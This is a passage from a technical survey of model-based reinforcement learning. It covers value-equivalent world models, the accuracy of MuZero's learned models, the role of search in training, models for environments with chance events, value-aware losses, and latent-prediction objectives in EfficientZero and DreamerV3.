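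For each task, a policy that chose actions at random collected a million transitions. The agents learned to predict transitions either by maximizing likelihood or by minimizing the difference between real and predicted Bellman updates. They learned rewards the same way in both conditions. They then used the model to find a policy, which the researchers evaluated in the real environment.

To test the claim about limited capacity, the researchers restricted the models. In Four Rooms and Catch, every predicted transition had to pass through one of a small number of hubs. The model picked a hub based on the current state and action, then picked the next state based on the hub. With few hubs, many states have to share their predictions. In cart-pole, the models were neural networks with a similar restriction on their layers, and the conventional model minimised the squared error of the predicted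 next state, which replaces likelihood when nothing is random.

Value-equivalent models led to better policies in all the comparisons that Grimm and colleagues highlight, which used 30 runs per setting. The advantage was largest for the most restricted models, as the theory predicts.

For Four Rooms and Catch, the researchers first used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which they computed from the known rewards and transitions. A learning agent doesn't start with such functions, so the results with functions it can supply itself are more convincing. In Catch, these were the clusters of states just described. In cart-pole, they were five neural networks with random parameters, replaced by new ones at every training step. Value equivalence still did better with these functions, in some cases by a lot. However, all three tasks are tiny, and a million random transitions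 cover them thoroughly, so the experiments test the effect of limited model capacity but not of limited data.

Grimm and colleagues also suggest that the predictron, the value prediction network, TreeQN and MuZero have value equivalence in common. They say only MuZero uses both many policies and many functions, because they also count the probabilities in its predicted policy as functions of the state. They conjecture that this may explain why MuZero performs best. They did not test this, and MuZero also differs from the others in its search and training scale.

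### Matching several updates instead of one

Value equivalence becomes safer as the sets of policies and functions grow, but if they include all policies and functions, it requires a perfect model, which defeats the purpose. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a weaker condition that avoids this.

They begin by comparing the results of *k* updates in a row, and call a model order-*k* equivalent if these results match. The results after fewer updates can be anything. One of the constructions in their proofs, in its smallest form, has two states and a single action. The agent alternates between the states A and B, and earns 1 on leaving A and 0 on leaving B. In the model, the agent never moves. It stays in A forever and earns 0.526 at each step, or stays in B forever and earns 0.474. With γ at 0.9, two updates of any function *v* give, for state A,

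environment: 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × v(A) = 1 + 0.81 × v(A)

model: 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 + 0.81 × v(A) ≈ 1 + 0.81 × v(A).

The same works for B, where both results are 0.9 + 0.81 × v(B). So this model is order-2 equivalent for every function and every policy, though it gets each single reward and each single transition wrong. It also passes after four or six updates, but fails after three. In general, a model that matches *k* updates also matches any multiple of *k*, provided the set of functions includes everything the updates produce. (MuZero's loss would reject this particular model, because it compares every predicted reward with a real one.)

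As *k* grows, the starting function matters less and less, because the update multiplies it by γᵏ. In the limit, only the policy's value remains. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if

ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in the set,

where *v_π* is the value function of the policy in the environment and *ṽ_π* its value function in the model. The motionless model passes this test as well, since both it and the environment give A a value of about 5.26 and B about 4.74. The condition no longer mentions a set of functions, so one has to choose only the policies.

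We can check proper value equivalence for a policy by updating the policy's true value function once with the model. The model passes if the function doesn't change. Repeated updates with the model converge to the model's own value function from any starting point, so a true value function that the update leaves unchanged must be the model's value function too. Proper value equivalence tests each policy only on its own value function, whereas ordinary value equivalence tests every policy on every function in the set.

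### What an equivalent model may get wrong

The function *w* ruled out the model that predicted *a* or *b* instead of *c*. But suppose the episode ends after each of these states, with a reward of 0 from *a*, 1 from *b* and 0.5 from *c*. Then no policy has *w* as its value function, and the model is properly equivalent.

Many models can be equivalent to the environment even when the set contains every policy, because some functions of the state are not the value function of any policy. In the environment with three states, states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, so a model may divide its probability between them in any way. A function that was 1 at state 2 and 0 at state 3 would reveal a wrong division, but no policy has that value function. In environments where the values of different states can vary more independently from one policy to another, fewer errors can cancel out.

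Grimm and colleagues prove a more general result about irrelevant features. Suppose that a state has two parts, such as the ball and paddle and the drifting clouds, and that the values of all the chosen policies depend only on the ball and paddle. A properly equivalent model must give the correct values for those policies, but its clouds can follow any dynamics. The proof constructs a separate model for each possible cloud pattern, in which that pattern appears after every move, so 1,000 patterns give at least 1,000 properly equivalent models. Under ordinary value equivalence with all functions, at most one model would qualify.

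In most games, the condition on the policies limits the result to policies that ignore the clouds. A policy that moves the paddle left whenever a cloud covers the corner of the screen has a value that depends on the clouds, so a model with a frozen sky would get this value wrong. Freezing the sky still doesn't harm planning here, because the constructed models keep the rewards and the movements of the ball and paddle correct for every action.

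Bisimulation is one of the best-known earlier notions of equivalence for decision problems. It merges two states if they give the same immediate rewards and lead with the same probabilities to the same merged states. Bisimulation would also remove the clouds, but it would keep a state that always leads to *c* separate from one that leads to *a* or *b* with equal chance, even though both are worth 0.45. Grimm and colleagues also see a difference in purpose, since bisimulation guides the choice of state representation, while value equivalence guides the learning of a model once that representation is in place.

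### Why planning still finds the best policy

Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly equivalent for all policies, then a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Any model in the set can therefore be used to find an optimal policy, even though many of them are wrong.

If the model's best policy were not the best in the environment, some other policy would have a higher true value in at least one state and no lower value in any other. But the model gives both policies their true values, so the other policy would also be better in the model, and the first could not be the model's best.

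This argument needs only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, because at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. More models qualify if they need correct values only for deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues give an example in which a model gives the correct values for all deterministic policies but not for a policy that chooses at random, because only the random policy can move back and forth between two of the states. In Four Rooms, as model capacity fell, models trained only on deterministic policies began to plan better than those trained on both deterministic and random policies.

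The set of policies can't safely shrink any further without more knowledge of the environment, because any deterministic policy left out may be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it.

### A model that moves diagonally

The Four Rooms experiments in the second paper used a larger grid of 104 cells, in which the agent moves as intended 80% of the time. Grimm and colleagues started with 120 random models for each of several values of *k* and trained each model for 500,000 steps. At larger values of *k*, the trained models ended up further apart, and a wider range of models produced good policies in the real grid.

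They then picked one properly equivalent model at random and simulated 5,000 paths of 30 steps in it, starting from a corner of the grid and following the policy that is optimal in the real environment. They did the same in the environment itself. The agent often moved diagonally in the model, although the environment allows it to move only up, down, left and right.

The values are right only if these impossible moves balance out. A diagonal step towards the goal puts the agent in a cell worth more than any it could really have reached, so the model must offset the gain, for instance with some probability of ending up in a worse cell. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* works the same way on a smaller scale. The simulated paths would misrepresent how the agent can move, but the values computed from them would be correct.

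A properly equivalent model, by definition, gives every policy in its set its true value. The model in the experiment was trained on 100,000 policies, on average half of them deterministic, so its values are only as close to the true ones as that training made them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a perfectly equivalent model of the same grid would move diagonally as often.

### What the theory establishes about MuZero

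MuZero does not train on the condition for proper value equivalence directly. But Grimm and colleagues derived an inequality that connects the two:

C × (average MuZero loss) ≥ ‖ v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π ‖².

The right-hand side measures how much the true values of the policy π change after *K* updates with the model, where *K* is the number of steps MuZero unrolls the model in training. If the values don't change, the model is properly equivalent for π in the states that the policy visits. The loss times a positive constant is at least as large as this change, so driving the loss to zero would also drive the change to zero.

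The proof splits the error into two parts that the loss already penalises. The first is the distance between the agent's value estimate *v* and the true values *v_π*, which the loss includes through the value prediction for the current state. The second is the difference between the results of updating *v* with real experience and with the model, which the loss includes through the value prediction after *K* simulated steps and the rewards predicted along the way.

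To get this result, Grimm and colleagues simplify MuZero in several ways. They use squared errors, whereas MuZero predicts rewards and values as probabilities over a range of numbers. They leave out the policy part of the loss. They assume that the value found by the search equals the value predicted by the network. They also assume that all the training data come from π, with states weighted by how often π visits them in the long run, whereas MuZero also trains on games played by earlier policies. Finally, they assume that the value estimate's largest error is less than *g* times its typical error, for some fixed number *g*, which rules out extreme errors in rare states.

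The constant in the inequality is C = a · b, with

a = γᴷ · (g + γⁿ) / (1 − γⁿ) and b = a + K + 2,

where *n* is the number of real rewards in the value target. In Atari, MuZero used γ = 0.997, K = 5 and n = 10. The number *g* can't be less than 1, and with g = 1 the constant *C* is already about 4,760. A loss of 0.01 would then be compatible with an error of almost 7. If a value estimate is wrong only in a state that the agent visits once in a million steps, *g* has to be at least 1,000, and *C* becomes vastly larger.

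The result is even weaker when rewards or next states are random. Even a perfect model can't predict each individual outcome, so the loss never reaches zero. The inequality shows what MuZero's training is meant to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model is accurate.

The most important limit is that the inequality covers only the policy that generated the data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. The grid has 104 cells and four actions, which gives 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, or about 4 × 10⁶².

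A model can be properly equivalent for one policy and still lead to a bad plan. Suppose the cleaning robot's model correctly predicts the reward of 10 for going to the charger, but also predicts a reward of 2 for every step spent waiting, which actually earns nothing. The model is properly equivalent for the policy of always going, because that policy never waits. But planning with the model gives waiting forever a value of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot would stand still and earn nothing.

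MuZero has some protection against this. It explores, so its data include actions other than the ones it rates highest, and it keeps learning from what happens when it acts on a bad prediction. The robot would soon learn that waiting isn't worthwhile. But that protection comes from collecting new data, not from the inequality.

### Adding past policies to MuZero's loss

If training on more policies makes a model safer for planning, it might improve MuZero. Grimm and colleagues tested this by keeping 128 copies, saved during training, of the parts of the network that predict values and policies. They added a loss that trained the current model to predict the values of these past policies as well. They corrected the value targets for the difference between the current policy and each past one, because the rewards came from the current policy.

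They ran both versions on 57 Atari games for 500 million frames, a fortieth of what the original MuZero used, and repeated each run three times. Neither version reused old games. The version with past policies had a higher median score relative to human players, and a statistical test across the games gave p = 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Its average score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and the same in 4.

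Some of the differences were large. The score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 in Road Runner and from about 28,000 to 142,000 in Seaquest. It fell from about 79,000 to 54,000 in Wizard of Wor and from 53 to 25 in Robotank. Both versions scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

Grimm and colleagues call the improvement small but significant. It fits the theory but is weak evidence for the theory's explanation. The additional loss also gave the network more to predict, which could have improved its latent states without making the model equivalent for more policies. The experiment did not measure how accurate the model's values were for any policy, and 128 earlier versions of the same agent are far from covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues leave open what guarantees hold for smaller sets of policies, and how the theory changes when a model is only approximately equivalent,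 as every trained model is.

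## Does training produce an accurate model, and does planning with it help?

A trained model may not be value equivalent. To measure how far MuZero's models fall short, He and colleagues used three tasks without chance events: Cart Pole, the Atari game Breakout, and Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires thrusters to land a small spacecraft. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander for a million, and 20 on Breakout for 500,000. (Their list of settings gives only ten random seeds for Breakout, so there may have been fewer than 20 agents.) They saved each agent at several points in training so they could test early models as well as finished ones.

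### Comparing predicted and real rewards

The test starts from a state that the agent visits in normal play and a sequence of *h* actions. The researchers carry out the sequence in the real environment and add up the discounted rewards. They then encode the same starting state, feed the same actions to the dynamics function and add up the predicted rewards. The value prediction error is the difference between the two sums:

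error = | Σ γᵏ · uₖ − Σ γᵏ · rₖ |

Here *u* is a real reward, *r* is a predicted one, and *k* runs from 0 to *h* − 1. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, γ is 0.997, and a sequence of ten actions keeps the pole up throughout. The real sum is about 9.87. If the model predicts that the pole will fall after six steps, its sum is about 5.96, and the error is 3.91.

He and colleagues evaluate a whole policy by averaging the differences over the action sequences it might produce, then taking the absolute value. An overestimate for one sequence can therefore offset an underestimate for another, which makes the test lenient. The test also leaves out the values that *f* predicts, which the search uses too.

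The models should be most accurate for the agent's own behaviour policy, because that policy collected the training data. Their errors were close to zero over one or a few steps, but grew steadily with the horizon, up to the limit of 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the models for the same number of steps, so the test didn't require longer predictions than training did. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

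### Actions the agent rarely takes

Planning can improve on an agent's habits only if the model is right about actions that the agent doesn't usually take. To check this, He and colleagues tested all 256 possible action sequences per state, using sequences of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two tasks. They ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. The pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable.

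Many of those 256 sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so errors on them might not matter. In a further test, He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the behaviour policy that the same agent had followed at another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models had large errors when they evaluated later policies. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, a deeper search with that model won't find that policy.

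The effect was weak in Breakout, perhaps because different policies receive similar rewards within 5 steps. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors grew considerably in all three tasks, and the mismatch between models and policies from different times increased.

These errors do not necessarily lead to bad decisions. A model that overestimates every action sequence by 3 points still ranks the best one first. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tests the ranking directly. It restores a simulator to the same state several times, carries out a different action sequence each time, and checks whether the model correctly predicts the differences between the outcomes. He and colleagues tested whether an agent could plan with their models, but did not measure rankings.

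### Searching with and without the policy prior

In the planning tests, He and colleagues replaced the predicted value at the end of each simulated path in MuZero's search with a random rollout, a series of randomly chosen actions simulated in the model. Without the value function, any success had to come from the model or the policy prior. In some tests they also replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions, which they call free search. They ran the same searches with the true rules of each environment for comparison.

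| Task | Free search with the learned model | Search with the prior, compared with the prior alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly successful, far below free search with the true rules | Better, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed | Better, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed | No better |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with the prior and the learned model still improved the policy much less than planning with the true rules.

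He et al.'s explanation is that the prior keeps the search where the model is accurate, because it favours actions that are common in the training data and the search seldom tries others. They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Searches with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than searches without it, and the model predicted rewards more accurately along their simulated paths.

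In AlphaZero, which plans with the true rules, the prior mainly saves time. In MuZero it also protects the search from the model's errors, although nobody designed it for that purpose. However, the prior also keeps the search away from good actions that the agent has not yet discovered.

He and colleagues speculate that the model may matter less as a simulator than as a way for the network to represent values and policies. Applying *g* several times before *f* gives the network a more powerful structure for estimating values than networks that look only one step ahead, such as DQN, have. Their experiments don't test this idea directly.

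Their results have several limits. The free search is a harsh test because random rollouts lead the model through sequences that are rare in its training data, and MuZero does not normally use such rollouts to evaluate states. With its ordinary search, the agent scored much higher than its prior alone throughout training, though He and colleagues note that the value function may account for part of the gain. The tasks are few, small and deterministic, and the Cart Pole and Lunar Lander networks were tiny, with latent states of 8 and 10 numbers. The results apply only to training without auxiliary losses, the additional training objectives that later versions of MuZero use. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that errors partly cancel within the search tree, so a single path's error may overstate the error of the search as a whole.

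*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which studies a different agent, supports one part of the account. It argues that a world model must keep learning while the policy improves, because a changed policy visits new states and proposes different actions. But it is more favourable to models as predictors. Its agent compares candidate actions by predicting the next state for each and estimating that state's value. When the estimated difference between two actions was large, these comparisons were more accurate than those of a network that estimated each action's value directly. However, this world model learns from the next observation, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on rewards and values has the same advantage.

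### What planning adds during training

If MuZero's model supports only modest improvements, the search must contribute to the agent's success in some other way. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on how it does so. The paper separates three uses that MuZero makes of its search. The search provides targets for training the policy, chooses actions while the agent collects data, and chooses actions when the finished agent plays.

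They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three simulated control tasks. They trained each variant ten times on each task. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

| What the search does | Median score |
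|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Looks further ahead for training targets | 68.5% |
| Looks one step ahead for targets and chooses actions during training | 66.7% |
| Looks further ahead for targets and chooses actions during training | 90.3% |
| Does all of this and chooses actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning thus came during training. The policy prior had learned from the search, and by the end it could do almost as well without it. Sokoban, Go and a running task gained more from better targets, and the other five tasks gained more from better data. Search in the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing up a jointed arm.

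The search also did not have to be deep. In most tasks, limiting the tree to two steps during training made little difference to the policy the agent learned, and even in Sokoban and Go the results were still reasonable. The number of simulations mattered more. Performance generally improved with more simulations, but in many tasks too many hurt performance. Two were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. He and colleagues mention later work in which an improved search played Go well with as few as two or four simulations per move.

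Hamrick and colleagues' experiment is six years old and tested one algorithm, so it can't settle how today's agents should plan. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) cites the history of robot control as evidence for planning at decision time. TD-MPC2, which plans before every action, is stronger than the Dreamer agents, which use their model only in training, but it has to predict about 9,200 latent states per action. These agents also differ in many other ways, whereas Hamrick and colleagues varied the use of search within a single algorithm.

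*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) is a more controlled test on a TD-MPC-type agent. It changes the links between planner and learning in three ways, then removes one change at a time. On a difficult balancing task, every removal lowered the average score. Removing the change to the value function's targets lowered it most, from 387 to 186. This agrees with the older finding that what the agent learns from its planner matters a great deal, but the size of the effect is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs (the 387 average had a standard deviation of 255).

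### More search, better models and new mazes

In a test that excluded Go, Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per action, compared with 10 to 50 in training. The full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search. But with 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. The additional search raised scores slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but lowered them in Minipacman. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate along the longer simulated paths.

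Planning with the real simulator raised the median score only about 2 points above the standard agent's. It should have helped much more if the dynamics function were the only source of error. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with more than double the score at 625 simulations, but there the simulator included information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Another experiment shows a second source of error. Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper and ignores the prior. Scores collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest predicted value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that just followed its prior.

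Since the simulator made no errors, the fault had to lie in the value function. Like the dynamics function, it had learned from the agent's own play, and its values were often wrong for states that follow unlikely actions. Breadth-first search tries those actions as readily as any others, so it tends to pick actions whose values are too high. Hamrick and colleagues found these errors by replacing the learned model with the simulator, whereas He and colleagues found errors in the model itself by removing the value function. In both studies, the policy prior had been keeping the search away from the errors.

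Newer agents have additional protection. TD-MPC2 also uses a policy prior to guide its planning. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes how TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and computes its training targets from the lower estimate of two networks chosen at random. This reduces the influence of an overestimate by any one network.

In Minipacman, planning helped agents somewhat in unfamiliar mazes when they used an accurate model, but very little when they used the model they had learned. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. The real simulator helped more, particularly for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Researchers often expect planning to help in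 unfamiliar situations. Zidan and colleagues, for example, write that search at decision time lets an agent adapt to states unlike those in its training data and recover from errors in its model or policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) fits these results better, warning that errors in MuZero's model can bias the search over long horizons.

Hamrick and colleagues add that the tasks may have been too easy for planning to matter more, since search helped little on most of them in the final test. They also note that they trained each agent on a single task, mostly in deterministic environments that the agent could fully observe.

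### When outcomes depend on chance

In backgammon, what happens next depends on the dice, but MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how this can mislead the search.

Suppose the cleaning robot can open the door to a room whose floor is dry half the time and wet the other half. Cleaning a dry floor earns a reward of 10, cleaning a wet floor damages the robot and earns −10, and leaving earns 0. An experienced robot looks at the floor and cleans only if it is dry, so opening the door is worth 5 on average, without discounting. In the robot's records, "open, then clean" has always earned 10, because the robot never cleaned a wet floor. A deterministic model trained on these records predicts 10 for the sequence.

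The model can still predict the correct value of 5 for the moment after the door opens. But when the search goes one action further, it reaches "clean" with a predicted reward of 10, and the more often it follows that path, the closer its estimate for opening the door gets to 10. If staying outside gives a reward of 6, the robot should stay outside, but after a long enough search it will open the door. More experience of the same kind won't correct the error, because the robot still cleans only dry floors. It would have to clean a wet floor now and then to get records that contradict the model.

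*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless found that MuZero did surprisingly well in environments with chance events, and gave the policy prior as one reason. If the floor is dry only 30% of the time, the robot usually leaves, so the prior for "clean" is low and the search tries the misleading path less often. When the floor is usually dry, the prior favours that path and does not help the search avoid it.

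In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) dealt with the problem by giving each possible effect of an action its own discrete code and searching over the codes as well as the actions. Stochastic MuZero, described by Schrittwieser (2022) in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, developed the approach further by splitting each step in two. A deterministic function first computes an afterstate, the situation after the action but before chance has intervened, such as a backgammon board after a player's move and before the next roll. The model then gives each possible chance outcome a probability, and another function computes the next latent state from the afterstate and one outcome.

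The search tree now alternates between nodes where the search chooses the agent's action by MuZero's usual formula and nodes where it samples a chance outcome from the predicted probabilities. In the robot's case, the search would reach a dry floor half the time, where cleaning earns 10, and a wet floor the other half, where leaving earns 0. The average would approach the correct value of 5.

To learn the outcomes, an additional network assigns each next real observation one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is. Observations therefore influence the training of Stochastic MuZero more directly than that of the original, although the model still doesn't have to reproduce them. No one specifies what the codes stand for. After training, the model used 21 codes in backgammon, the number of different rolls of two dice, and only one in Go.

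Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as standard MuZero. In backgammon, it used a far smaller search to beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a conventional program that examines several million positions per move. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, it did much better than standard MuZero. Schrittwieser reports that it also outperformed earlier programs that had access to the game's rules, but *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero's average score of about 510,000 points as comparable to those of other learning methods.

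### Do the training losses lead to the right values?

Chance can also make the training itself go wrong. In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) studied this for MuZero's value loss and for Farahmand's iterative method, which learns the values separately from the model.

They first proved that a deterministic model can be enough to predict average values if the states form a continuous range and values and transitions change smoothly across it. Under those conditions, some state always has a value equal to the average over the possible next states. For the robot, that would be an imaginary state worth 5, between a dry floor worth 10 and a wet one worth 0. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. It also covers only the average value of the next state, whereas the robot's mistake appears one action later.

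Their other main proof concerns how MuZero learns values. Suppose the robot has a perfect random model, which simulates a dry floor half the time and a wet floor half the time. During training, the simulated floor may differ from the one the robot finds in the real room, but the loss still compares the value of the simulated floor with what happened on the real one. Whichever floor the model simulates, the real one is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so predicting 5 for both floors gives the smallest squared error. Training therefore moves the predicted values of dry and wet floors towards each other, although the model is perfect. MuZero's full loss also compares the predicted value of each encoded real observation with its own outcome, which should keep the two values from merging completely.

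Voelcker and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid to run while they added random noise to its actions. With little noise, all methods kept their performance. With the most noise, the agent with MuZero's loss dropped to the level of an agent whose model had no value-based training. Farahmand's method also lost performance, but less.

A 2025 follow-up, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, corrects the explanation. The bias comes from randomness in the model. If the model is deterministic, both losses can lead to correct average values, even when the environment has chance events. With a random model, both can favour a wrong one even in an environment without chance events. Standard MuZero has a deterministic model, so it avoids this bias, though its search can still make the robot's mistake. The humanoid experiment seems to have used deterministic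 models too, so the drop at high noise may have had another cause.

An example in which the floor is dry 70% of the time shows why random models go wrong. An accurate model simulates a dry floor 70% of the time, independently of the real one, so the two floors differ in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. A model that always simulates a dry floor is wrong in only 30% of cases. Each mismatch adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, so the average losses are 42 and 30, and training selects the model that always simulates a dry floor. With that model, the predicted value of the next state is 10 instead of 7.

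The follow-up corrects the loss by drawing several samples from the model, measuring how much their values vary, and subtracting this variance. The variance is 21 for the accurate model, so its loss falls to 21. The variance is 0 for the other model, so its loss remains 30, and the accurate model now has the lower loss. This correction fixes how the model is trained, but MuZero's loss still ensures only that the values are right on average, not for each state. The follow-up therefore recommends learning the values separately, from real transitions or ones simulated with the model.

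It lists Stochastic MuZero among the methods that use a random model without adjusting the loss. The problem may be smaller there because training gives that model the code of the outcome that occurred, so the simulated and real floors should usually agree.

On 1,000 small, randomly generated problems per setting, the corrected version of Farahmand's loss gave the most accurate value predictions whenever the problems involved substantial randomness, and made no difference when they involved almost none. The follow-up also includes seven control tasks with a simulated humanoid and dog. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the humanoid's performance but had less effect on the dog's.

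The choice between random and deterministic models was less simple than the theory suggests. Random models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. The follow-up attributes this to the way random models can make it harder for the value function to exploit errors in the model. Deterministic models with Farahmand's loss did best on the humanoid tasks.

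## What is gained and lost when observations are not predicted?

After every action, an agent receives a new observation as well as a reward. MuZero's model never has to predict the observation, but other world models also use it as a training signal. An observation-predicting model learns to reconstruct the observation itself. A self-predictive model instead learns to predict the next latent state, which an encoder network computes from the next real observation.

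### What each loss asks of the latent state

Suppose a model simulates the actions that the agent really took and arrives at a predicted latent state ŝ. Let *o* be the real observation at that point, and *s* the latent state that the encoder computes from it. In simplified form, the losses are

rewards and values: (u − r)² + (z − v)²

latent prediction: −(ŝ · s) / (‖ŝ‖ ‖s‖)

observation prediction: −ln p(o | ŝ)

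The loss for rewards and values compares the predicted reward *r* and value *v* with their targets *u* and *z*, as in MuZero, which also predicts a policy. The loss for latent prediction is the negative cosine similarity of two vectors, which reaches its minimum of −1 when they point in the same direction. The loss for observation prediction falls as the model gives the real observation a higher probability.

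Training on rewards and values forces the latent state to contain what affects the score and lets it drop everything else. But each step gives the model only a few numbers to learn from, while a colour screen of 96 by 96 pixels contains 27,648. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds that rewards are often rare and that value targets are noisy because they depend on the network's own estimates. Until the agent scores its first point, a model that gives every situation the same latent state can fit all the reward and value data.

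Latent prediction supplies a target with hundreds of numbers at every step, whether or not there is a reward. But the encoder produces that target. If it outputs the vector (1, 0) for every screen, the model can always predict the next latent state perfectly, and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. This failure is called collapse. Even without collapse, the loss only requires a latent state whose future the model can compute, so an encoder may keep information about clouds that drift steadily and lose information about a ball that bounces erratically.

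Predicting observations prevents the latent state from collapsing to a constant, because a constant state cannot reconstruct different screens. *MuDreamer* (2024) notes that in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, all information about the observations has to pass through the latent state. In the paddle game, this includes information about the clouds, which a model with limited capacity may keep while losing information about the ball.

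### How designers prevent collapse

One remedy is to treat the encoder's output as a fixed target, so that training pulls the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction. A constant latent state would still have the lowest possible loss on this prediction. Training on rewards and values also helps once they vary, because a constant latent state can't predict them.

Redundancy reduction works on the latent state itself. It rewards the model when each number in the predicted vector rises and falls with its counterpart in the real one, which a constant number can't do, and penalises overlap between different numbers. This forces the latent state to carry varied information, though not necessarily information that matters for the task.

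Dreamer combines a decoder with latent prediction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, whose encoder gives a probability distribution over codes for the current screen. Before it sees the screen, another part of the model predicts this distribution from the past. With *D* as the difference between the two distributions, the loss at each step is

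loss = −ln p(screen) − ln p(reward) − ln p(continue) + max(1, D) + 0.1 × max(1, D).

"Continue" stands for whether the episode goes on. The two terms with *D* train different parts of the network. The larger one improves the prediction, and the smaller one makes the encoder's codes easier to predict. When *D* is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both terms have no effect, so the encoder gains nothing by discarding more information to make its codes more predictable.

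The right strength for the smaller term used to depend on the environment. According to Hafner and colleagues, three-dimensional scenes need strong pressure to simplify because they contain much detail that is useless for control, while games with a still background need weak pressure because a single pixel may matter. They found that combining the threshold with the low weight of 0.1 worked for both, so DreamerV3 could use the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task with rare rewards, from scratch and without human data.

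### EfficientZero and two hours of play

EfficientZero, the agent that Ye and colleagues built, adds latent prediction to MuZero. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, its loss is

loss = reward error + policy error + 0.25 × value error + 2 × latent error.

The latent error, which the paper calls a consistency loss, applies latent prediction to five consecutive simulated steps. Before the predicted and real states are compared, both pass through a small additional network, and the predicted state then passes through a second one. The search doesn't use these networks.

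Ye and colleagues tested the agent on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps (about two hours) of play per game. They then removed its three additions to MuZero one at a time: the consistency loss, a network that predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward, and a correction for value targets that come from old games. The scores are again relative to a human player.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
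|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the correction for old games | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| Without predicted reward sums | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

Removing the consistency loss lowered scores the most. The score fell in 21 games, rose slightly in four and stayed the same in one, although Ye and colleagues write that the results were much poorer in all the games. Breakout, Boxing and Demon Attack account for about half the drop in the mean. The drop in the median is better evidence of a broad effect, because a few games cannot cause it.

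Scores for single games are less reliable. Without the consistency loss, the agent scored 237 in Breakout in this comparison but only 12 in another, which ended training slightly earlier. The second comparison covered eight games, and the agent did worse without the loss in all of them. EfficientZero randomly shifts and brightens the screens when computing this loss. Leaving out these changes had mixed effects in the second comparison, so most of the benefit seems to come from latent prediction itself.

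The experiment is strong evidence that a model learns too slowly from rewards, values and policies when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence about agents with plenty of data, such as the original MuZero, which had 50,000 times as many frames per game. Ye and colleagues report that with plentiful data, the consistency loss still speeds up training but the correction for old games is unnecessary.

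The benefit of the consistency loss is doubtful in board games. *LightZero* (2023), which compares variants of MuZero, found that the loss slowed early learning in noughts and crosses under one common training method. Successive positions in that game differ by a single mark, and the paper suggests that the loss can interfere with the rest of the training when its settings are wrong. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* compared training with and without the loss in Go and Breakout and found no clear trend in playing strength. But every version it tested also had a decoder, so none learned from rewards, values and policies alone.

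### What the Dreamer agents learn from images

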